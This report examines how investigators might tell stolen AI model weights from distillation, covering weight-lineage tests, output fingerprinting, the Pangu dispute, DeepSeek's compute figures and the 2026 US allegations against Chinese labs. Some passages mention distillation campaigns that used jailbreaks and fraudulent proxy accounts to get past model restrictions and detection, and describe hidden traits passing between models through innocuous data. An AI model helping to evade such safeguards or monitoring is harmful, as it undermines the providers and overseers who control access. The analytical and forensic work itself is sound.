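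1. For each block, multiply the two tables to get M = W_out × W_in. This is a square table, d by d, that roughly describes how the block changes its input.
2. Remove the part of M that training produces in every model. Training builds up a pattern along the diagonal of M, so subtract the average diagonal entry from each entry on the diagonal.
3. Rescale what is left so that tables from different models have the same overall size.
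4. Match each block of one model with a block of the other and measure how similar their tables are. The average over all blocks is the lineage score, which is 1 for identical models and about 0 for unrelated ones.
5. Score the original model against several models that are known to be independent. If the suspect's score is higher than all of theirs, call it related.

The second step is essential. When Thakur and Khoury used only the diagonal pattern, the test's AUC was 0.417. AUC is the probability that a test scores a randomly chosen derived model higher than a randomly chosen unrelated one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

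For their main language-model experiment, they trained small models of about 30 million weights on simple children's stories and made altered copies of them. They then scored 45 pairs:

| Suspect model | Pairs | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Quantised copy | 6 | 0.999 |
| Copy with a small trained add-on merged in | 3 | 0.998 |
| Copy trained once more on the stories | 3 | 0.980 |
| Copy with 30 to 70% of its weights set to zero | 9 | 0.937 |
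| Student distilled from the original | 3 | 0.002 |
| Independently trained model | 21 | 0.003 |

The lowest score for a copy was 0.855 and the highest for any other model was 0.004, so the AUC was 1. Distillation made the students' answers slightly more like their teachers', but the students' weights looked no more related to their teachers' than those of unrelated models did. If this holds for large models, comparing weights can distinguish weight theft from distillation, which compute figures cannot do reliably.

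Thakur and Khoury also tried the test on public models. They compared the 7-billion-weight version of Meta's LLaMA-2 with three known descendants and seven independent models with the same layout. Two descendants scored above 0.99. The third, Code Llama, scored 0.336 because Meta had trained it much further on code. None of the independent models scored above 0.0004, so the test was right in all ten cases.

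The test made no errors, but it was tried on too few models to show that its error rate is zero. The fifth step guarantees only that an unrelated suspect has at most a 1/(n + 1) chance of beating all n independent models, which is one in eight for the LLaMA-2 comparison. The wide gap between 0.0004 and 0.336 suggests that the true rate is much lower. However, the two models being compared and the independent models must all have the same number of blocks and the same d. A closed frontier model may have a layout that nobody else uses, in which case its owner would have to calibrate the test on models from its own training runs.

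Swapping the two models gives the same score, so the score can't show which model came first. Investigators would need dates or training records for that. Someone who reuses weights may also try to disguise them, and no published test works against every disguise.

### Marks left by the random start

Before training begins, a lab sets the model's weights to random numbers, which a computer generates from a starting value called a seed. In *Transformers Are Born Biased*, Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) found that these random weights already bias a model toward certain tokens. When they fed random text to an untrained model with 1.2 billion weights, it predicted the same token, out of about 50,000, for up to 10% of the inputs. With a different seed, the model predicted a different token most often.

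Training hides this preference but doesn't fully erase it. SeedPrint, a test by Li and colleagues, uses what remains. They run two models on the same random inputs and record the values in the last layer before the output. They find the positions in that layer where both models have unusually high average values, and measure how strongly the two models' values at those positions correlate. If noise would produce correlations that high less than 1% of the time, they conclude that the models share an origin. The test needs the model's internal values, which in practice means having the weights file, even though it doesn't compare weights directly.

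SeedPrint was tested on models trained from four seeds on the same text in the same order. It linked each trained model to its own starting weights and to none of the others tested, so identical data did not make two models look related.

SeedPrint also recognised all five of the public LLaMA-2 descendants in the test, whose developers had trained LLaMA-2 on between 5 million and 500 billion further tokens. The evidence was weakest for the two with the most further training. The probability that noise would explain the match was 0.0005 after 48 billion tokens and 0.002 after 500 billion, against a cutoff of 0.01. Five hundred billion tokens is about a quarter of what Meta used to pretrain LLaMA-2. A thief with plenty of compute could train a stolen model for longer than that, and these results don't show whether the mark would survive.

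A 1% cutoff also produces false alarms. If each comparison had a 1% chance of a false match, comparing one suspect model with 50 unrelated models would have about a 40% chance of producing at least one. A match found by searching many candidates is therefore weaker evidence than a match with a model that investigators suspected beforehand.

### The Pangu dispute

In July 2025, a group calling itself the Honest AGI Community used a simpler weight test to accuse Huawei of building its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B instead of training it from scratch (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*). Alibaba had published Qwen's weights, so the dispute was about credit and honesty rather than theft of a secret.

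For each of four tables of weights in every layer's attention mechanism, the method calculates the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the weights vary. This gives four curves that run from the first layer to the last. The method then rescales the curves so that only their shape matters and calculates how closely the curves of two models correlate.

The correlations between Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, an average of 0.927. Most pairs among the twelve models that Yoon and colleagues compared had correlations between 0.3 and 0.7. Pangu uses only part of its weights for each token, while Qwen2.5-14B uses all of them, so Huawei would have had to convert one design into the other to build Pangu from Qwen2.5-14B. Yoon and colleagues also checked known descendants. One was a model that Alibaba had openly converted in this way from an older Qwen model, and its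 curves had stayed similar to the original's.

Reuters reported that Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied building Pangu by further training another company's model. The lab said it had designed the model for Huawei's own Ascend chips and had followed the licences of the open-source code it used. The Pangu team also objected that the method finds close matches between other models that nobody accuses of copying.

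The accusers' own figures partly support this objection. Correlations between different Qwen models ran from 0.4 to 0.9, so two models can come close to Pangu's 0.927 when one company trains them with similar methods. Each curve has only a few dozen points, and neighbouring layers tend to have similar values. Two curves that both rise towards the last layers will correlate strongly for that reason alone. Twelve models make only 66 pairs, too few to show how often unrelated models would reach 0.927.

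Li and colleagues later tried the method on small models whose ancestry they knew. A model they continued training on computer code had a correlation of only 0.489 with the original, while an unrelated model they continued training on children's stories had a correlation of 0.950. In these tests, the correlation seemed to depend more on the similarity of the training text than on ancestry. This doesn't settle the Pangu case, because Yoon and colleagues had warned that the method may fail for models with fewer than a billion weights, and these were probably much smaller. When Li and colleagues tested the five LLaMA-2 descendants, which have 7 billion weights each, every correlation was at least 0.948. The method therefore seems good at recognising large descendants, but nobody has established how often it wrongly identifies large independent models as descendants. On this evidence, the claim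 against Huawei is plausible but unproven.

The dispute also shows that a compute count might reveal little about copied weights. Huawei said it had trained Pangu on 13 trillion tokens. The model uses about 16 billion weights per token, so this would take roughly 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about as much as pretraining a model of Qwen2.5-14B's size on 15 trillion tokens. If Huawei had started from Qwen and then done all that training, its compute use would have looked normal for a lab that started from scratch.

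### Comparing wrong answers

If a company offers a model only as a service, outsiders can't read its weights or internal values. In *Stemma*, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) instead check whether the suspect model gives the same wrong answers as the original, as a teacher might to catch a copied exam. MiniCPM's developers did the same when they compared how their model and Llama3-V misread the bamboo slips.

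To build a test for a given model, Zhang and colleagues start with 3,000 questions from MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions in many subjects. They ask the original model each question four times, rotating the options so that each appears once under each letter. This prevents a bias toward one letter from being mistaken for a preference for an answer. They keep a question only if the model chooses the same wrong answer in more than half of the rotations. Right answers are of little use because most good models share them.

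Some wrong answers are also common among models, perhaps because the question is badly worded. The researchers therefore ask an unrelated model, Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, the same questions and drop any that it gets wrong in the same way at least half the time. They pick 40 questions from the rest, favouring those where the original model strongly prefers its wrong answer and Phi-3.5-mini rarely chooses it. They ask the suspect model each question in all four rotations. The score is the share of these 160 answers that match the original's mistakes.

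In one example, the original was Qwen2.5-7B. Its chat version made the same choice as the original on 39 of the 40 selected questions. Qwen3-1.7B, a later Alibaba model that does not descend from it, matched on 10, the number expected from guessing among four options. On 40 randomly chosen questions, the chat version matched on 32 and Qwen3-1.7B on 21, so most of the test's power comes from choosing the questions well.

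Zhang and colleagues tried Stemma on 770 pairs of public models, of which 98 were related, and got an AUC of 0.967. With the threshold set to allow false alarms on no more than 1% of unrelated pairs, the test found 86 of the 98 related pairs. It also worked when they changed the instructions given to the suspect or let it look up documents, changes companies often make when they turn a model into a product.

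A test that wrongly flags 1% of unrelated models can still mislead if theft is rare. If 100 of the 10,000 models an investigator checks descend from the original, the test would find about 88 of them and wrongly flag about 99 of the others, so fewer than half of the accusations would be right.

A test's error rates can also change a great deal from one experiment to another. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, built a test called LLMPrint from prompts optimised to make a model prefer one token to another. They reported a high detection rate and almost no false alarms on about 700 variants of five models. When Zhang and colleagues ran LLMPrint on their own 770 pairs, its AUC was 0.516, barely better than guessing. They had used plain text to build the tests for pretrained models, but prompted most suspects in the chat format that the suspects' makers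 recommend, and they think this change of format made the older tests less accurate. When they used plain text throughout, another older test slightly beat Stemma on AUC, although Stemma still caught more descendants at the 1% false-alarm rate. The inventors of each test also chose the conditions for judging it, so the error rates they report are probably close to the best case.

Zhang and colleagues also did not test whether a lab's own pretrained model would pick up a teacher's mistakes through distillation, which is the case that matters most in disputes between frontier labs. Some models in the 770 pairs are called distillations, but their makers trained an existing model further on a teacher's outputs, and the researchers count such a model as a relative of the model whose weights it kept. A lab's own model might pick up the mistakes, since a student trained on thousands of the teacher's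 answers also learns from the wrong ones. A strong match in wrong answers could therefore mean either stolen weights or heavy distillation.

### When shared data looks like shared weights

Models can also give similar outputs because their developers trained them on the same text. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *TokenPrint*, measured this effect by giving 32 open-weight models 250 unfinished texts, such as "The capital of Bhutan is". For each text, they listed the 20 tokens that each model rated most likely to come next. They calculated the similarity of two models' lists by dividing the number of tokens on both lists by the number on at least one. Two lists with 13 tokens in common contain 27 different tokens in total, so their similarity is 13/27, or 0.48.

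The main results come from a layer near the end of the model, and reading that layer requires the weights. But a version that used only the five most likely tokens in the final output, which some commercial services disclose, was about as good at recognising related models.

| Relationship between the two models | Pairs | Similarity | After allowing for shared vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same training text, separate weights | 3 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
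| One fine-tuned from the other | 3 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Successive generations from one developer | 30 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| No documented relationship | 418 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

The first row compares Pythia models, which were trained in several sizes on the same text in the same order. They share no weights, yet they resembled each other more than DeepSeek's fine-tuned models resembled the Qwen and Llama models they were built from. The last column corrects for the higher chance agreement between models with the same list of possible tokens, and the first two rows are almost equal there. With only three pairs in each row, it is safest to assume that this test can't tell shared text from shared weights when the score is in the middle of its range. A very high score is stronger evidence of shared weights. Qwen2.5-32B and its chat version scored 0.81, higher than any other pair.

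GPT-2 and Meta's OPT, which different companies trained on overlapping web text, scored 0.40 without the correction, about the same as the fine-tuned models. Wu and colleagues also prove that, in general, if two different histories can produce the same outputs, no score that depends only on those outputs can tell the histories apart.

Wu and colleagues also tried to detect distillation from DeepSeek-V3 through its paid service. They compared the first word of its answers with those of 13 other models. Two of DeepSeek's distilled Qwen students agreed with it on 85% of the prompts, but two ordinary Qwen3 models agreed on 86%. The students as a group did not stand out from other Chinese models. Distillation was visible only when they compared a model before and after it. Llama-3.1-8B agreed with DeepSeek-V3 on 69% of the prompts, and DeepSeek's distilled version of it agreed on 79%. An investigator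 would need a copy of the student from before the distillation to make that comparison.

### Traits that pass between models with the same start

In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues found an effect that depends much more on shared weights. They instructed a copy of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano to love owls, then had it produce lists of numbers. They kept only numbers in the right format, so nothing in the lists referred to owls, and trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on them. The fresh copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12% before training.

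The preference mostly failed to pass from teacher to student when they were different models, but it did pass between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly started from the same weights. The researchers proved a result that helps explain this. Suppose a teacher and a student start from identical weights, and training has changed the teacher slightly. A sufficiently small training step on any of the teacher's outputs then can't move the student away from the teacher, and generally moves it closer. If the two models started from different weights, the same outputs push the student in directions that have little to do with the teacher's trait.

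Investigators could, in principle, use hidden traits to tell weight theft from distillation. A lab that distils Claude into its own pretrained model will copy what is visible in Claude's answers, including facts, style and mistakes, but its model should not acquire a trait that left no visible sign in those answers. If a rival's model did have such a trait, shared weights would be the more likely explanation. A separate model that a thief trained on a stolen model's answers should not pick up its hidden traits either.

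An investigator could also use the experiment to test whether two models share an ancestor. The victim would give a copy of its model a harmless preference, have it produce lists of numbers, and train a copy of the suspect model on those lists. If the suspect model acquired the preference, the two models probably had a common ancestor. The victim would need either the suspect model's weights or permission to train a copy of it. A negative result would not rule out theft, because the thief might have trained the model so much further that the effect no longer works. A positive result could have an innocent cause, such as both companies building on the same open-weight model.

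### Models that give another company's name

People often suspect theft when a rival's model says it is Claude or ChatGPT. TechCrunch's December 2024 article *Why DeepSeek's new AI model thinks it's ChatGPT* reported that DeepSeek-V3 had claimed to be ChatGPT in five of eight answers in one informal test. It also noted that Google's Gemini, when asked in Mandarin, sometimes claimed to be the Chinese company Baidu's chatbot. Google had more compute than Baidu and little reason to steal its weights.

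A company's chatbot may give the name of another company's model for several ordinary reasons. The web has contained many ChatGPT conversations since 2022, and a model trained on that text may learn to answer "ChatGPT" when asked what it is. Distillation can teach it the name more directly. The name may also come from an instruction that users don't see. Zhang and colleagues describe how the software for Qwen2.5's chat models adds a sentence stating that the model is Qwen, made by Alibaba Cloud, unless someone supplies another instruction. A company could write any name there without changing the weights. A service might also forward its customers' questions to Claude, in which case the name would be correct and the weights would still be on Anthropic's servers.

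A careful thief would also train away the victim's name. Suppose, using invented figures, that half of stolen models still gave the victim's name and that a fifth of independently trained ones gave it for innocent reasons. An investigator who put the chance of theft at 2% before the test should then raise it to only about 5% if the model gave the name. The name would be strong evidence only if independently trained models almost never gave it.

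### Stolen methods and models that nobody can examine

None of these tests detects stolen methods. A lab that uses a stolen recipe to train its own model starts from its own random weights, so a comparison of weights should find nothing unusual. One possible exception is a lab that runs the victim's training code with the same layout and seed. Its model would begin with the same random weights as the victim's, so SeedPrint might report a shared origin even though the lab never had the victim's trained model. Stolen training data could make two models' outputs more alike, but so could public data that both labs used.

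Access also limits who can run the tests. The comparison by Thakur and Khoury requires both sets of weights. Stemma needs only ordinary answers from the suspect model, but it requires the original model's scores for each possible answer. If the original is a closed model, its owner usually has to run the test or let a trusted outsider do so.

When a Chinese lab publishes its weights, an American company can easily download them and compare them with its own. The 2026 accusations against Chinese labs described here concerned distillation rather than copied weights. This is only weak evidence that the published Chinese models do not descend from American ones, because a victim might keep quiet and the comparison by Thakur and Khoury works only if the layouts match. To run any of these tests on a model that outsiders are never allowed to use, investigators would need an insider, a court order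 or a copy of the file.

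## What is observed of Chinese labs' compute and results

Usually only the owner of a closed model can run a lineage test on it, so everyone else has to rely on compute and test scores. The best-known debate based on such evidence began in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, which it had released a month earlier. Nvidia's share price fell about 17% as investors asked whether good models still needed so many chips.

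### DeepSeek's reported training runs

DeepSeek published unusually full figures for V3. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), it pretrained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, which calculate as fast as Nvidia's H100 but exchange data with each other more slowly. Pretraining took just under two months. DeepSeek worked out the cost by assuming a rent of $2 an hour for each chip:

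| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Further training on longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

The figures for V3 are consistent with each other. The model has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion for each token, so pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Spread over 2.66 million chip-hours, that is about 340 trillion FLOP a second per chip, roughly a third of an H800's peak in 16-bit arithmetic. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses general formulas and gets similar results of 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and 2.5 million chip-hours.

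These checks show that the reported run was large enough to train a model of V3's size on 14.8 trillion tokens, but they can't confirm that DeepSeek used that many. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, took the cost at face value but pointed out that outsiders can verify only the size of the model, not the number of tokens.

According to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), Meta used 30.84 million chip-hours to train Llama 3.1 405B, 11 times as many as DeepSeek used for V3, and the result was no better. Llama 3.1 405B uses all of its 405 billion weights for every token. V3 uses only 37 billion because it is a mixture of experts, a model that sends each token to a few of its many small sub-networks. Meta trained on a similar number of tokens, about 15 trillion, so this 11-to-1 ratio of active weights accounts for nearly all of the difference in chip-hours.

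DeepSeek did not need to steal the idea of a mixture of experts, because researchers had been publishing work on it since at least 2017. Making 37 billion active weights perform as well as 405 billion was harder. DeepSeek had already tested much of its design in V2, which it released in May 2024. Amodei called DeepSeek's engineering innovations genuine and impressive.

R1 cost much less than V3 because DeepSeek only had to post-train it. The R1 paper at first gave no compute figures, which Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek Debates*, took as a sign that DeepSeek had more chips than it had suggested. A later version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that DeepSeek ran 512 H800s for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero, an experimental version, and for about 80 hours to train R1. It used another 5,000 chip-hours to prepare examples for fine-tuning. The total was 147,000 chip-hours,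 or about $295,000 at the same rental price.

Training R1-Zero took 101,000 chip-hours, about 4% of V3's pretraining compute. Before DeepSeek published the figure, outsiders had estimated about a fifth, which shows that estimates of post-training compute can be far off.

### The hardware behind the final run

Patel and colleagues, of the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, tried to estimate the spending that DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure left out. They believed DeepSeek and High-Flyer, the hedge fund that had set it up, shared about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H800's generation, including about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. They estimated the cost of the servers at about $1.6 billion and of operating them at another $944 million. One of DeepSeek's inventions, a way of compressing what the attention mechanism has to keep in memory, took several months of staff time and many chip-hours to develop.

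If the estimate is right, DeepSeek had far more chips than the $5.6 million suggested. Amodei could not confirm the 50,000 figure, but guessed that it was within a factor of two or three of what the largest American AI companies had. The 10,000 H800s alone could have completed V3's reported run in 12 days, or a run three times as large in five weeks, so one can't tell from the chip estimate whether DeepSeek understated its training compute.

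Some of the chips may have been undeclared. Amodei noted that the United States had banned sales of H100s to China since the chip's release, so he thought any H100s DeepSeek had must have been smuggled. Nvidia said DeepSeek's work fully complied with export rules.

### Was DeepSeek ahead of the trend?

Amodei argued that V3's training cost fit the existing trend of falling costs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the Anthropic model people compared it to, was trained 9 to 12 months earlier for a few tens of millions of dollars. He guessed that the cost of reaching a given quality falls about fourfold a year. He also judged V3 to be worse than Sonnet, by about the difference that twice the compute would make, and called this estimate generous to DeepSeek. Multiplying the two factors, he concluded that it would be normal for V3 to cost an eighth as much to train as American models developed a year before.

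His figures also allow an estimate of DeepSeek's apparent efficiency. If Sonnet cost $20 million to $40 million, Anthropic could have matched V3 in December 2024 for $2.5 million to $5 million. DeepSeek reported $5.6 million, so its apparent efficiency was between 0.45 and 0.9. Dollars are only a rough substitute for FLOP, but an efficiency in this range can be explained without stolen weights.

Amodei had an interest in the conclusion, since he runs a competitor and wrote the essay to defend limits on chip exports. The fourfold rate and the factor of two are his own guesses. But Patel and colleagues reached a similar view. They wrote that V3 beat OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had come out seven months earlier. They were not surprised that a newer model needed less compute.

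A result that fits the trend doesn't clear a lab of theft either, because stolen methods and good independent work could both give an apparent efficiency between 0.45 and 0.9. Amodei explicitly took no position on whether DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of Western models.

The apparent tenfold gap in compute between R1 and OpenAI's o1 looked more suspicious, but it is no evidence of theft. Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek used 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for R1 and OpenAI about 4 × 10²⁵ for o1, and the two models performed about equally on some tests. However, Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o, and it inferred GPT-4o's compute from test scores.

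Google had released its own reasoning model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a month before R1, which is another reason to think an honest lab could have built R1. Patel and colleagues noted that Google's model was cheaper to use than R1 and beat it on the reported benchmarks, though Google had reported only three.

### Compute spending in 2026

According to an April 2026 comparison by Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and OpenAI spent even more. Epoch AI tentatively guessed that the overall gap between American and Chinese labs had not changed much over time. It expected the gap to grow in the near term, because American companies were building data centres with millions of chips while export rules limited Chinese companies. Tang Jie of Zhipu AI had also suggested that the gap between American and Chinese AI might be widening.

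Total spending is a poor guide to training efficiency, because it also covers experiments and serving customers. A lab that spends a tenth as much as a rival overall can still put a quarter as much compute into its best model. Epoch AI found that the gap in training compute between the leading American and Chinese models had grown, though not dramatically. It called this comparison confusing, because the models with the most compute aren't always the best. It suspected that ByteDance's Doubao Pro, for example, was inefficient for its size.

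Epoch AI also found that MiniMax and Zhipu AI used much more compute for experiments than for their final training runs. This is only weak evidence that neither company had stolen a leading lab's record of its experiments, since a thief might use the compute it saved to try new ideas.

### How far behind Chinese models are

The size of the capability lag depends heavily on the choice of tests. For example, the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, planned to publish its 2.8 trillion weights, and published results on 35 benchmarks. K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. All three American models had come out within the previous 49 days, so on these results K3 had nearly caught up.

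The analyst scaling01 (2026) doubted this in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* because of Moonshot's choice of tests. Two thirds of them measured vision or the ability to carry out tasks with tools, and none seriously tested mathematics. The analyst then calculated K3's lag on two broader indexes.

One index, from the company Artificial Analysis, gives each test a fixed weight, with more than half of the total going to coding and tasks with tools. On this index K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. The other, Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, estimates the difficulty of each test and then finds the level of general ability that best explains all of a model's scores. K3 scored about 155.5 points, between OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, which put it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which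 was seven months old.

The Epoch figure was preliminary because the analyst calculated it from the few results available within days of the launch. The 90% interval for the score was 153.9 to 158.2. Fitting smooth lines through the American and Chinese records on the same index gave a lag of 6.1 months.

| Date | Model | How the lag was judged | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | Amodei's comparison with American models | 7 to 10 |
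| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | Time since OpenAI announced o1 | about 4 |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Epoch AI's index, preliminary | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Late 2026 | Best Chinese models | Estimate by 80,000 Hours | 6.5 |

The rows use different methods, so small differences between them mean little. Apart from the Artificial Analysis figure, the lags are between 4 and 10 months, with no clear trend. The lag also shrinks on the day a Chinese lab releases a strong model and grows until the next such release, so a change of a month or two is not evidence of theft.

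Release dates can also understate the lag. Anthropic's staff had a version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. If Chinese labs release their models sooner after finishing them than Anthropic does, the lag is longer than the table suggests.

K3's scores are evidence against Moonshot having lightly modified a stolen copy of Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. A copy would have kept the original's mathematical ability as well as its coding ability. The scores can't rule out that Moonshot used a stolen model privately, for research or to write training data.

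The lag gives a rough estimate of apparent efficiency. Suppose a Chinese lab is 6.5 months behind and the leader's effective compute grows fifteenfold a year. The leader's model then has about 4.3 times the effective compute of the Chinese one. If the Chinese lab used a tenth as many FLOP as the leader for its final run, its apparent efficiency was 10 ÷ 4.3 ≈ 2.3 times the leader's, too high for a lab that had only the leader's methods. If it used a quarter as many, its apparent efficiency was about 0.9 times the leader's, which either stolen methods or good independent work could explain.

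The answer also depends on how fast methods improve. If they improve tenfold a year instead of threefold, the leader's effective compute grows 8.3-fold in 6.5 months, and the lab with a tenth of the FLOP has an apparent efficiency of only 1.2. Nobody can do this calculation for K3 from its published size alone, because the result also depends on how many of its weights K3 uses for each token and how much text Moonshot trained it on.

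### The distillation allegations

Distillation is the best documented explanation for results that seem too good for a lab's chips. According to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*, OpenAI said soon after R1 appeared that it and Microsoft had been banning accounts they suspected of distilling OpenAI's models, and DeepSeek was one of the companies OpenAI investigated. Patel and colleagues also thought that some of DeepSeek's training data seemed to come from OpenAI's models.

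In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimated that these exchanges contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens, according to CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026). Anthropic described networks of fraudulent accounts, including one that ran more than 20,000 at once. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its requests to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic has since accused Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign against Claude, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

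The US government then took up the complaint. On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal agencies a memo about "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) quotes the memo's claim that actors mostly based in China used jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's restrictions) and proxy accounts to avoid detection. A State Department cable named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation*.

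On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published the fullest accusation, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (the name Zhipu AI now uses abroad) of extracting billions of tokens since at least late 2024, and said distillation was "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. They thought the Chinese government was probably aware of it. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that the agencies offered no direct evidence of state direction.

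None of these accusations is about stolen weights, according to the agencies' summary and the press accounts. The routes the agencies listed were paid subscriptions, cloud services, and resellers that hide where a request comes from. All of these give access to a model's answers while its weights stay on American servers. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) described the April memo as saying that foreigners were "cracking into" American networks to extract models, but the passages other outlets quoted from the memo concern proxy accounts and jailbreaks.

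China has denied the accusations each time. Its embassy in Washington called the April claims "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. In September an embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, called the agencies' allegations a deliberate attack on China's development in AI. None of the six companies responded to The Next Web's requests for comment. These general denials don't answer the detailed claims about accounts and traffic, but most of the evidence for those claims is in the accusing companies' server logs, which outsiders can't inspect.

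Release dates weaken one of the advisory's claims. According to SecureWorld, the agencies wrote that DeepSeek had distilled American models to train V3 and R1, and listed Claude 3.7, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 among the sources. All four came out after the original V3 and R1, so they could have contributed only to the updated versions that DeepSeek released later. Of the models listed, only the GPT-4 variants were old enough to have helped with the originals.

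### What distillation saves

Distillation saves little pretraining compute because it supplies too few tokens to replace the pretraining text. Lambert's estimates of the text obtained by the three companies that Anthropic accused of distillation add up to only 1 to 3% of the 14.8 trillion tokens on which DeepSeek pretrained V3.

The same amount is very large for post-training. CNAS cites an estimate that DeepSeek's fine-tuning examples for R1 came to 6.4 billion tokens. If the three companies shared the Claude text equally, each received 8 to 21 times that much. (CNAS calls the difference "orders of magnitude", which overstates it.) CNAS lists four ways to use a stronger model:

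- The developer can ask it to write training examples.
- The developer can get it to reveal its step-by-step reasoning, and train a new model to reason in the same way.
- It can filter errors and duplicates out of data that the developer already has.
- It can grade the new model's attempts during reinforcement learning, which helps with tasks that a simple program can't check, such as converting a large program to another coding language.

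A lab that did all this without a competitor's model would have to pay experts or run a strong model of its own. With distillation, much of that work runs on the competitor's chips. Filtered data can also make pretraining more efficient, so the saving extends beyond post-training. Epoch AI cites Olmo 3, an open model trained with the help of distillation, which beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens. Epoch AI treats that as an upper bound on the gain from the methods used, and distillation was only one of them.

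The agencies also said that DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure was misleading because it left out the cost of distilled data. The figure did omit that cost, but buying the data would have added little. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, 10 billion tokens would cost $100,000, less than 2% of the figure. Making equally good data itself would have cost DeepSeek much more, but nobody has published how much.

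Distillation also could not have cut the compute count by much. DeepSeek reported 5,000 chip-hours for V3's post-training and 147,000 for R1-Zero and R1, about 5% of the total for V3. If distilled data helped, it mainly made the models better for the same compute.

Distillation therefore leaves a pattern between those left by stolen weights and stolen methods. A lab that distils has to pretrain its own model, as a lab with stolen methods does, so the pretraining shows up in its chip use. Its apparent efficiency can exceed 1, as with stolen weights, but only by a modest factor. Its gains should also be largest in the skills it chose to copy, and arrive soon after a competitor releases a better model.

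Kimi K3 may be an example. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that U.S. agencies said Moonshot had distilled 18 American models, including Fable 5, to train its K2 and K3 models. Moonshot announced K3 only 37 days after Anthropic released Fable 5, so it would have had to collect Fable 5's answers, train on them and test the result in that time. If K3's pretraining took anything like the three months that Epoch AI gives as an example, it began before Fable 5 was available, and Fable 5 could have contributed only to the later stages of training. K3's strength in coding and weakness in mathematics fit this explanation, but they would also fit a lab that cared more about coding.

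### How much of the progress is distillation?

The agencies call distillation the core of the Chinese companies' strategy, while Toner told the Senate in April that it was probably not the main reason they keep up. Both can be true, because a lab can rely heavily on a technique that accounts for only part of its results. Toner also said AI companies have to balance stopping misuse against keeping their products easy to use, so some distillation will probably continue despite their efforts.

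CNAS argues that distillation campaigns must have a substantial effect, because the accused companies are skilled and face fierce competition, and running the campaigns for no benefit would be a "remarkable strategic error". It adds that China has fewer firms that sell expert-written training data, which suggests that its labs depend on distillation for such data. It quotes Fudan University researcher Wang Xiang as saying that Chinese AI companies must end their "reliance on shortcuts".

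These are reasons to think distillation is worth its cost, and it doesn't have to help much to be worth a few million dollars. The most specific estimate available is still Epoch AI's guess of a several-fold saving, which is based on evidence it calls patchy. Epoch AI adds that a lab still has to run large-scale reinforcement learning itself to get a model that reasons well across many kinds of task.

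American labs have distilled each other's models too. According to Engadget, Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that his company xAI had used OpenAI's output to train its models. Epoch AI considers xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 inefficient for their size, so training on a competitor's outputs doesn't guarantee that a model will look efficient.

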